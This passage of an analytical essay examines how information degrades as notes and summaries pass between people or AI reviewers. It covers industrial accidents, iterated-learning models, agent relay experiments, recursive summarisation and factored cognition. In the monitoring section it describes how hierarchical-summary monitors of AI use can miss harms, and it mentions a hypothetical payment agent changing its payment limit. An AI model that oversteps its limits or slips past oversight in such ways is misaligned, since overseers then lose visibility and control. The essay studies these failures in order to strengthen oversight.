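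At 10:30 p.m. the inspector wrote on the turnover sheet that he had "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots", then went home. (Elsewhere the NTSB gives the wording as "helped mechanic pull boots".) The entry contained none of the four parts of a binding finding. A reader could learn from it that work on the boots had begun, but not that the left edge had no top screws or that the plane must not fly until somebody put them back.

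Even a perfect entry might have changed nothing, because the night inspector had come in early and read the sheet at 10:05, before the entry was written.

The other channels failed too. The evening supervisor had started the job as a favour to the night shift and never gave his mechanics the work cards, where they should have recorded unfinished work. The night supervisor asked a different evening supervisor whether anyone had started on the left side. That supervisor looked up at the tail and said no. One night mechanic did get a spoken handover and saw the bag of loose screws, but he wasn't assigned to the plane. He passed the information to a colleague, who later didn't remember the conversation.

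The night shift decided to leave the left boot for another day and finished the right one outside in the dark. The plane flew to Laredo that morning without incident. The left leading edge tore off on the way back, as the plane descended at a higher speed.

One requirement in this case was written down but not followed. The airline's manual listed stabilisers among the parts that need a separate inspection after any work, and the cards for the boots had "Yes" circled for this inspection. But staff believed that boots didn't need it. The night inspector who signed off the job took a cursory walk around the tail. The NTSB concluded that the inspection should have been compulsory.

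It named the probable cause as the failure of maintenance and inspection staff to follow procedures that were generally adequate. It also blamed managers for not enforcing the procedures and the Federal Aviation Administration for not noticing. One board member, John Lauber, dissented because he thought this placed too little blame on senior management. He argued that skipping steps must have been normal at the airline, because so many people had skipped so many of them.

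### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, describes what the night shift wrote in the logbook as minimal and unclear.

The refinery was restarting a unit after maintenance. During the night, an operator pumped raffinate, a flammable liquid, into a 170-foot tower until the gauge read 99%. The gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and the liquid had in fact risen to about 13. He then paused the start-up with the tower's outlet valve closed and left about an hour before his shift ended. The log entry for the day shift read: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM is the unit, and to pack equipment is to fill it. The CSB also gives a shorter version, "Packed raff with raff.")

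The day operator took this to mean that the tower contained liquid. He didn't know that the night shift had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers. He also couldn't learn from the entry which steps of the start-up were complete, or that he must not pump in more liquid until some could flow out. His colleague on the night shift could add little, because someone else had done the filling.

At a meeting of shift directors that morning, a supervisor also heard that the start-up could not go ahead because the storage tanks were thought to be full. That message never reached the operators, and another supervisor told the crew to start. The operators then misunderstood one another about which product the tanks couldn't take, and the day operator kept the outlet valve closed. Liquid flowed into the tower for more than three hours with almost none leaving, until the tower overflowed and liquid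 escaped from a vent stack.

Other conditions that should have held up the start-up were met only on paper. The procedure required someone to test every control valve and alarm first. A supervisor initialled the valves as working although operators had told him that one of them didn't move. Technicians had to abandon the alarm checks for lack of time, but the form showed them as complete. A false note like this is more dangerous than a vague one, because a careful reader would conclude that somebody had done the tests.

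A better log entry might not have prevented the explosion. The day operator knew the valve was shut and saw a reading of 97%, and he thought both were normal. The written procedure already required an open outlet and a level of 50%, but its text described it as a guide, managers let staff mark any step "not applicable", and staff had departed from it in most start-ups in the previous five years. They might also have disregarded a log entry that repeated the rule.

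The CSB also found many causes unrelated to notes. The gauge showed the liquid level falling while it was rising, and a backup alarm never sounded. Separate screens showed the liquid entering and leaving the unit. One person, probably exhausted after at least 29 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts, was running three units, and the experienced supervisor had left for a family emergency. BP had put occupied trailers close to a vent stack of an outdated design, and everyone who died was in or near them. The CSB attributed much of this to years of cost-cutting and to BP judging its safety by its low rate of personal injuries. BP had no policy on handovers between shifts.

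## Notes written from earlier notes

Every note leaves something out, and the losses can add up when reviewers write each note from the previous one instead of from the record. Repeated summarising loses information beyond what is lost by keeping a note short.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the standard way to study how an account changes as it is passed along in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person reads a story and retells it, the next reads only that retelling and retells it, and so on. The stories got shorter, and details that Bartlett's English participants found strange tended to drop out or become more familiar.

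### The pull of prior beliefs

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where such a chain ends up. They wanted to explain how languages change when each generation learns from the previous one, but the same mathematics applies to notes.

In the model, everyone in the chain starts with the same prior, meaning how likely they think each possibility is before seeing any evidence. Each person sees only what the previous person produced and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. She then picks a view at random, with each view's chance equal to its posterior probability, and produces a message based on it.

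Suppose every reviewer starts out believing there is a 20% chance that an AI agent has a problem. Each reviewer writes a one-word note, "problem" or "fine", which matches her own view 90% of the time. Slips and unclear wording account for the other 10%.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem and a note is right 90% of the time. The probability that there is a problem and the note correctly reports it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that there is no problem and the note wrongly reports one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A reviewer who reads "problem" should therefore believe there is a problem with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If she reads "fine", the same calculation gives 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%.

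These figures give the chance that a belief survives one handoff. If the previous reviewer believes there is a problem, the next one does with probability 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.626. If the previous reviewer doesn't believe it, the next one does with probability 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.094. Applying these two numbers repeatedly gives the following:

| Handoffs | Chance of believing in the problem if the first reviewer did | If the first reviewer didn't |
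|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |

After five handoffs, the first reviewer's view hardly matters. Both columns are approaching 20%, the prior that every reviewer held before seeing any evidence. Once the chance reaches 20%, it stays there, because 0.2 × 0.626 + 0.8 × 0.094 = 0.2. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens for any set of hypotheses, as long as the chain can get from any view to any other. It happens because every reviewer applies the prior again, while the first reviewer's evidence enters the chain only once.

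Clearer notes slow the drift but don't stop it. If notes match their writers' views 99% of the time, the chance is still 79% after five handoffs and falls to 23% after about fifty.

If each reviewer adopts the likelier view instead of choosing one at random, the outcome depends on both the prior and the quality of the notes. With a 20% prior, a reviewer who reads "problem" is 69% sure there is one, so she believes the note. Along the chain, the chance that a reviewer believes there is a problem then drifts towards 50% instead of 20%. With a 5% prior, the same note raises her belief to only 32%, so she dismisses it, as does every later reviewer, whatever note they read.

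That second case is more worrying because oversight often involves looking for rare problems. The reviewer's response is reasonable, since one word from a colleague is weak evidence of something so unusual. But the first reviewer may have had much stronger evidence that a one-word note couldn't convey.

In the model, reviewers after the first have no evidence except the note. In most relays, each reviewer also reads new material, so a recurring problem has more chances to be noticed. The model fits a one-off finding better, such as the payment agent's two retries on day one.

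Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which people learned how one quantity depended on another, and each person's answers became the next person's examples. Within one to four people, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship they had started from. Later work found similar drift in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to cause it. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners, so for AI reviewers these results are a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its exact speed.

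### Shortening a medical abstract five times

Summaries in a chain usually get shorter as they get further from the source, so either the shortening or the distance could explain a bad final version. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the two effects in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They took the abstracts of 16 widely discussed medical papers, each about 2,000 characters. They paid online workers to shorten these in chains to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and 64, with each worker seeing only the previous version. For comparison, other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstracts.

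At equal length, the chains did worse, especially on the most important facts. A summary from a chain was about 25 percentage points less likely to give the paper's conclusion correctly. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but the association reversed after the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The qualification became harder to follow at each step, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the finding.

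Minor facts survived the chains better than conclusions did. Of the facts that survived intact in the 64-character summaries, those about the study's participants made up 29% in the chains and 14% in the direct summaries, while conclusions made up 4% and 13%. Even when a conclusion was still in the text a worker received, it was less likely to survive the next step of a chain than to survive a direct summary. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think readers understand a conclusion better when they can see the abstract it came from.

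Expertise also helped less in the chains. When workers summarised the abstract itself, those who did well on a quiz about the topic lost fewer facts than those who did badly, but there was no clear difference when they summarised a summary. This suggests that putting the best reviewer at the end of a relay may be a waste, because some of what she would have recognised as important is already gone.

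But an intermediate summary can also help. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at summaries written from the best of the eight at the previous length. These kept most kinds of facts at least as well as direct summaries did, though the conclusion of the paper being summarized was one of the exceptions. A clear 500-character text is easier to work from than an abstract full of jargon. Keeping the source's key phrases instead of paraphrasing them also seemed to reduce losses in the later steps.

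Text also drifts when language models pass it along. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, all now old. They gave every model in a chain the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They measured the texts' toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

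Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. The other properties also moved towards particular values regardless of where they started, though more weakly. Rephrasing caused the least drift and continuing the text caused the most, which suggests that a model's own tendencies alter the text less when the instruction is narrow.

The effect of one step often didn't predict the effect of many. The difficulty of a text was about the same after one step but changed dramatically over a whole chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. So a company that tests summarisers on a single summary may choose the wrong one for a long chain of summaries. Perez and colleagues didn't measure whether facts survived. Also, writing a note is closest to their rephrasing task, where the drift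 was weakest.

### Eight lives and 300 characters

These chains all started from a finished text, but a reviewer partway through an investigation has to hand over something she has only partly worked out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this kind of handover with 56 small worlds, each a text program with hidden rules.

In one life, an agent reads a screen, sends a few actions, reads the result and continues until it runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal. Nobody tells it what the goal is. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

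One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent takes more than three moves, everything stops. The agent sees none of these rules on the screen, so it has to infer them from how the lamps respond and what happened just before each life ended.

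A complete statement of a world's rules fits in 300 characters. The weakest model that Liu tested reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when it had such a statement and in 0.6% when it had nothing. Each life started from a different position, so an agent couldn't help its successor by writing down a list of moves.

Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives:

| Arrangement | What each life starts with | What the writer of a note can read |
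|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Its own full history | No notes |
| Fresh agents with the record | The record of all earlier lives | No notes |
| Fresh agents, notes written from the record | A 300-character note | The record of all lives so far |
| Ordinary relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

Each row differs from the one above it in one respect, so the difference in their scores measures the effect of that change. From top to bottom, the changes are replacing the agent, compressing the record into a short note, and writing that note from an earlier note.

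All six models learned less in the ordinary relay than as a single agent. The scores below are averages for lives five to eight.

| Model | Ordinary relay | Single agent | Share of learning lost | Lives a single agent needed to match eight in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
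| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

The "share of learning" is the part of a single agent's improvement over an uninformed first life that the relay did not match. Relays kept improving up to the eighth life, so on average they learned slowly instead of getting stuck.

To find where the loss came from, Liu ran all four arrangements with three of the models, each on the ten worlds where its relay had lost the most. The figures are in marks:

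| Source of the loss | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the original agent, and Astra's fresh agents did slightly better.

Repeated compression harmed the two strongest models most. Writing each note from the record, with the same 300-character limit, recovered 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of Sol's. It recovered only 40% of Terra's, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at summarising a long record.

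These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Liu chose worlds where the gap was large. Some of that gap was presumably bad luck, which another run would have reduced anyway. But Sol also played all 56 worlds with notes written from the record, which avoids this selection problem, and still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%.

### Rules that nobody had worked out yet

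Unlike Bartlett's stories, the rules fairly rarely got garbled as the notes passed from agent to agent. Liu had another model read each note and answer questions about the rules of the world it described. When one of Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time.

The relays were much worse at adding facts. A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Sol's notes stated 30% of the facts correctly after the first life and 50% after the fifth, then stopped improving. False statements were uncommon, but only 16% of them were corrected in the next note, and 60% stayed false.

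According to Liu, a note contains what its writer has worked out. Some rules take several lives to discover, and until then each agent has only scattered observations that it can't interpret alone. Because the writer doesn't know these observations matter, it leaves them out, and the next agent can't compare them with its own.

The payment agent's two retries are this kind of observation. On day one, even an excellent reviewer had no rule to hand over.

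"Repeated compression" is also a slightly misleading name for the loss, because a writer with the full record can compare several lives and discover a rule that nobody in the relay knew before. On the worlds graded so far, which include the ten hardest-hit, Sol's later notes stated 47% of the facts correctly when it wrote them from the record, compared with 24% in the ordinary relay. Some of that gain must come from Sol working out more facts, as well as from summarising better.

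The pattern across worlds fits this account. Sol's relay lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that a single agent solved within two lives. It lost 0.62 marks in the 20 worlds that took the single agent three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that the single agent never solved.

Better models may not solve the problem. The two strongest models lost little in worlds they found easy, but the weaker ones had their largest losses in some of those same worlds. Liu concludes that with a stronger model, the loss shifts to harder tasks, the ones the model can only just learn. Companies tend to give stronger models harder work, so this shift matters more than Astra losing the smallest share of its learning.

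### Asking for better notes

Liu tried three instructions for improving the notes with Sol on its ten hardest-hit worlds, and none helped much. Asking Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised the average score only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. With a 1,500-character limit, asking it to mark the rules it had verified and record anything it couldn't explain gave 3.49, against 3.83 for the plain request.

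With the plain request, the note's score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 2.48 at 600 and 3.83 at 1,500, but rose no further at 3,000. Liu thinks a longer note can partly replace the record because it has room for raw observations as well as conclusions. When the writer had the record itself, a 300-character note scored 3.47, and longer notes scored no higher.

The writer of a ledger of open questions still has to decide which questions are open, and it can't list one it hasn't thought of. The ledger's failure is still a little surprising, since such a list looks like what an investigator should hand over. These results don't rule out that such instructions help when the writer already knows the important facts. For example, a writer that knows an approval is missing or an action is forbidden can be told to say so.

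The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses would be the same size in software engineering or other real work. All six models come from two providers, and the experiments that broke down the loss covered only three of them. The rules in a real investigation rarely fit in 300 characters, so compressing them even once might lose more than it did in these worlds.

### Human players who kept up

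Liu modelled the relay on an experiment with human players, which had much better results. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple, unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a written message for the next player. Players earned a bonus for their own results and for those of the next player.

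Later players got further and needed fewer key presses to finish a level. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the same games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after roughly the same number of lives. Eight people with two lives each did about as well as one person with sixteen, whereas Liu's eight agents did about as well as one agent with four.

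The comparison is imperfect because the individuals came from a separate experiment, and people with unlimited lives may take more risks. The individuals also restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new person in a chain started from the first level.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Liu's agents always faced a new version of the world, which made a list of moves useless, whereas Tessler's players faced the same levels as their predecessors. Many of the rules in Liu's experiment also took more than one life to discover. In the video games, a player could often learn within two lives that touching a monster was fatal, and then only had to write that down.

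The form of the messages may have mattered too. Each player's text box already contained the previous message, which the player could edit, extend or leave alone. About 80% of the edits were additions, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six over the chain. People who played badly changed less, so a good message could pass through a weak player intact, and performance often recovered with the next player. The doctors in Bhabra's experiment, who could copy from earlier notes, also lost little after the first handoff.

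Editing probably isn't the main reason, though, because Liu's agents gained little when asked to revise the inherited note. Message length might explain more, since the players had no 300-character limit. People may also be better at this than the models. Somebody could test this directly, because people can play a version of Liu's worlds.

### Running summaries

Compaction also usually produces notes written from earlier notes. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other programming agents build each new summary on the previous one, mainly to save cost. A later summary can't recover what an earlier one dropped unless the agent goes back to a source, as the data-processing inequality implies.

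*You don't need long context* (2026) describes two options for developers, summarising the entire history each time or summarising only the last summary and whatever has happened since. It also notes that models tend to give too much weight to events that recur in the history, whether or not they matter for what comes next. This is a problem for an overseer because the events that matter may be rare, such as two unusual payments in a long log.

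There are compromises between the two. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which operates a computer through its screen, updates its existing summary but keeps references to the sources so they can still be checked. Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, even though the agent that continues the work sees only the summary. This doesn't save the work of reading the record. If the record can't be kept, Liu recommends a longer summary.

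### Summaries of whole books

Reviewers rewrite facts fewer times when they merge summaries in a tree. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries. In a relay where each reviewer adds one entry to a running summary, the first entry passes through 1,000 notes. If reviewers instead summarise each entry separately and then merge the summaries ten at a time, every entry passes through four notes.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of novels. At the time, GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The same model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary of each novel remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten.

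The purpose was to let people supervise work they didn't have time to check in full. A person could judge one summary against the short text it came from, which made each training example more than 50 times cheaper than having someone read the whole book.

For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any of the separate steps, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary.

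One of these errors came from *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The model saw only the passage with the request and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues told their raters to judge each summary only against its immediate input. A rater checking a later step would have seen the proposal in that input and had no reason to object, so this kind of error could pass every later check.

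Wu and colleagues also describe a loss that occurs without any error. A novel may build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Every chapter summary can then be reasonable while the summary of the book misses a main theme. The tree of summaries has the same weakness as Liu's relay, because the details matter only in combination and nobody sees them together.

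The errors in the book experiment aren't peculiar to GPT-3, though the experiment itself is mainly of historical interest now that models can read a whole novel at once. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) point out that merging summaries can amplify a model's fabrications. They tested whether putting original text back into the process would help, using two Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, with automatic scores for accuracy and quality.

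Adding passages from the source generally produced better summaries than merging summaries alone. The version that most often performed best kept the intermediate summaries and added key source sentences as supporting evidence. Replacing the summaries entirely with source passages gave the largest gains on measures that compared the result with the source. Ou and Lapata expected this, since text built from source passages will naturally match the source. They still found the summaries useful for covering the whole document.

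Asking models to choose the passages by citing them worked least well, because they had trouble citing accurately. So a summary with references isn't necessarily easy to check, since someone has to confirm that the references point to the right passages.

### Monitoring AI use with summaries of summaries

Anthropic has applied the same method to oversight. In October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, one concern was behaviour that looks harmless in any single case. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

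*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built. A model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A second step combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and citations to typical interactions. Staff use the ratings to decide which reports to review.

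This arrangement brings together information from separate interactions, which is impossible when each interaction is checked alone. It also flagged some harms that nobody had listed in advance, such as attempts to buy components for explosives.

Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. These are good results for a model that is now old. Still, at a 2% failure rate, about four of the summaries for a user with 200 interactions would lack something important.

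The second-level reports were harder to test because they contain broader inferences. A reviewer read the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because a model that has misread a pattern may cite the interactions that best fit its mistake. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice.

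But this procedure checks mainly for false alarms. If a report makes a harmful user look harmless, the reviewer has no reason to open the interactions behind it. To estimate how often that happens, someone would also have to read the original interactions behind a random sample of reports that raised no concern.

The method works well for click farms because the clicking is likely to appear in every first-level summary. The payment agent would be a harder case. A summary of day one that reads "the agent paid 40 invoices" is accurate, and most raters would probably call it complete. The weekly report would then include the day-four change to the payment limit, but nothing to connect it with.

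## Whether judgement can be split into self-contained questions

A tree of reviewers avoids some of the losses in a chain of notes, but only if somebody can split the judgement itself into questions that fresh reviewers can answer. Factored cognition is a bet that this works for hard thinking in general. The bet rests on four premises:

1. A long task breaks into short ones.
2. A reviewer can answer each short question without knowing what surrounds it.
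3. Someone who never holds the whole problem can put the answers together.
4. Reviewers catch errors faster than errors accumulate.

Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting all four. The solution to one textbook exercise in linear algebra includes the step λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anybody who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what the exercise is about. If the proof has seven steps, seven people could check one each, though a couple of them would have to learn a definition first. But somebody had to find the proof first, and most of what reviewers judge doesn't come with a proof.

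### Twenty steps at 95% each

Suppose a judgement takes twenty steps and a reviewer gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Adding reviewers to each step reduces errors. If three reviewers, each right 95% of the time, answer each step separately and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%, and all twenty steps are right 86% of the time. With five reviewers per step, all twenty are right 98% of the time.

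This assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 2% of steps the attached material is misleading, so everyone who reads it gives the same wrong answer. Each reviewer is still right 95% of the time overall.

| Reviewers per step | All twenty right, independent errors | All twenty right, 2% of steps mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 98% | 66% |
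| No limit | 100% | 67% |

Adding reviewers can't raise the last column above 0.98²⁰, or 67%, because extra reviewers remove slips but don't help with a question that lacks the context it needs. Copies of one AI model probably share errors on more than 2% of questions, because they also have the same weaknesses.

Real judgements can tolerate more errors, because a wrong step doesn't always matter and the person who combines the answers may notice that one looks odd. In a tall tree of questions, whether errors build up depends on whether the people combining the answers notice them.

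Suppose each person in the tree asks five sub-questions and makes a mistake of her own 1% of the time. She also gives a wrong answer whenever she fails to notice that one of the five answers is wrong. If she misses one wrong answer in ten, the error rate levels off at about 2%, however tall the tree is. If she misses three in ten, the rate climbs from 1% at the bottom to 2.5%, 4.6%, 7.7%, 12% and 17% over the next five levels, and keeps climbing after that.

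The dividing line is roughly where the number of sub-questions times the share of errors the reviewer misses equals one. With five sub-questions, the reviewer has to catch more than 80% of the wrong answers. So a lot depends on how often people notice a wrong answer to a question they didn't work on.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought ran its relay trial from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematical insight and a working program. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

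It's hard to say how bad this apparent failure was. Ought thought that one of its players working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem (48 hours over 40 problems), so many of them ended after about as long as a single person might have needed. Only 25 of the 40 problems had a chain of more than five people.

The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, as Ought concluded, but nobody timed the same programmers working alone on the same problems, so we can't tell by how much. Most of the programmers worked on only a few problems and had little chance to learn how to split the work. A practised team, or one that had agreed on a method in advance, might have done much better.

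Some of the successes may not be evidence for dividing the work, because according to one second-hand account, a player would sometimes ignore the shared document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. But on at least one of the solved problems, called Prize Strings, the players did build on earlier players' work.

The longest chain is more informative than the totals. Its 41 players made substantial progress on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. Their program tracked which digits each number had used, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand the puzzle, then the program, and then that line, all in ten minutes. Hardly anyone had time to make a real check, so the 41 players gave far less protection than 41 independent checks would have.

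Some habits did help. Players began labelling their notes in square brackets and striking through text so that later players could see what to skip. On one problem, some players used their turns to tidy the document and write down clear next steps. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no obvious next step, and sometimes needing all ten minutes to read them.

The same participant got furthest when the notes described a definite task. For a problem about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But nobody could have turned the search for the bug in the long chain into a ten-minute question without already suspecting which part of the program was wrong.

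The relay tested the second premise only indirectly, because every player could read the whole problem and all the notes. Ought's later trials used trees, where each worker sees only one piece of the problem.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Checking an argument should be easier to divide than writing one, because its author has already split it into steps. In January 2020, Ought published a trial of this idea that used Roger Ebert's film reviews.

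An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that she was either at least 90% sure was right or at least 90% sure was wrong. She then supported the claim with a small tree of sub-claims, with quotations from the review under each one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim and its sub-claims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Another might see one sub-claim and its quotations, and estimate how likely the sub-claim was. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

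Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements on the trees and simpler versions of them. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance.

With the full trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the settings for this result after seeing the data. A step passed if nearly the most sceptical of its judges gave it at least 23%, a rule few people would have picked in advance.

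A simpler rule ranked the judgements of each claim from most to least sceptical and accepted the claim if the judgement a quarter of the way along was at least 50%. Its accuracy was 59%. (Ought's list of mistakes under this rule has nine false claims accepted and twelve true ones rejected, which would make the accuracy 57%.) Tossing a coin for each of the 49 claims would score 59% or better about one time in eight.

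It is also unclear whether the extra level of the tree had any effect. When judges saw quotations directly under the main claim, with no sub-claims, the best settings gave 65%. Ought says its results don't show a significant difference between the two versions. This matters because factored cognition depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones.

The mistakes are more useful than the scores. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and called the film a movie about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations would reasonably think the claim was probably true. But the film reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other remarks in the review suggest this, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college.

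Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that has a probability of more than 60% given the short quotation, but less than 10% given the whole review. The odds go from more than 3 to 2 in favour to more than 9 to 1 against. The rest of the review must therefore be strong evidence against the claim, more than 13 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

The second expert knew all this but could quote only about 200 characters to show it. The relevant remarks may be scattered over a 5,000-character review, and none of them settles the matter alone. So every judge could reason well about what she was shown and still be wrong about the film. Adding judges wouldn't help, since this is one of the steps that mislead everyone.

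The plainer rule let through nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world even though China had banned it. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite the ban.

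All of this fits the claim, but none of it shows that the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular. He was pleased instead by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

The procedure also rejected true claims when the evidence was spread too thinly. One review describes a film by listing its heroine's small humiliations, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole clearly shows that the reviewer likes the film, but almost no single sentence in it does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections.

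Ought calls the trial exploratory and lists many flaws. Its own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, though Ought left out judgements when people reported that this had affected them. Some of the failures look fixable. If the second expert had been allowed to write an explanation, for example, they could easily have stated the missing link in the argument about the Chinese ban.

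The case of the activists seems harder to fix. Someone who has read the whole review can tell the judge that the quotation is misleading, but the judge then has to take that person's word over the expert's, and the expert who wrote the false claim has also read the whole review.

### Workers who don't understand the whole

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a group of workers is supposed to solve problems that none of them could understand alone. An old objection to this idea begins with a thought experiment.

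Could a long series of workers invent Hessian-free optimisation if each knew arithmetic and could learn algebra in a day, but stopped work for good at the end of that day? This method trains neural networks using the curvature of a function without computing all of its second derivatives. Nobody has a simple metaphor that would teach it properly to someone who doesn't know calculus.

The workers might still succeed by following rules that none of them understands. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by looking up symbols in a rule book. The room may seem to understand Chinese, but the person inside couldn't use it to order the food she likes. Similarly, a worker with excellent judgement can apply it only to what she understands. If the group understands something that no worker does, the workers' good intentions don't protect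 anyone from the harm that understanding could do.

Defenders of amplification reply that they never relied on good parts making a good whole. On their view, a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches for ways to achieve a bad goal. They want to start with weak workers who do no such searching, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. They accept that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that the scheme would then have failed.

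The defenders also accept that amplification can't do better than one person with unlimited time to think. But they expect that even people with a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. The main disagreement is over this expectation, which depends on whether hard thinking can be divided. The defenders hoped to settle it by finding and running simple tasks on which the two sides expected different results.

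Another part of the dispute applies directly to ordinary oversight. It's easy to run a program and confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to confirm that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory chips to send out a radio signal. Self-contained questions are usually about whether a piece of work does what it should. Checking whether it does anything else has no natural limit, so it's hard to hand over as a small question.

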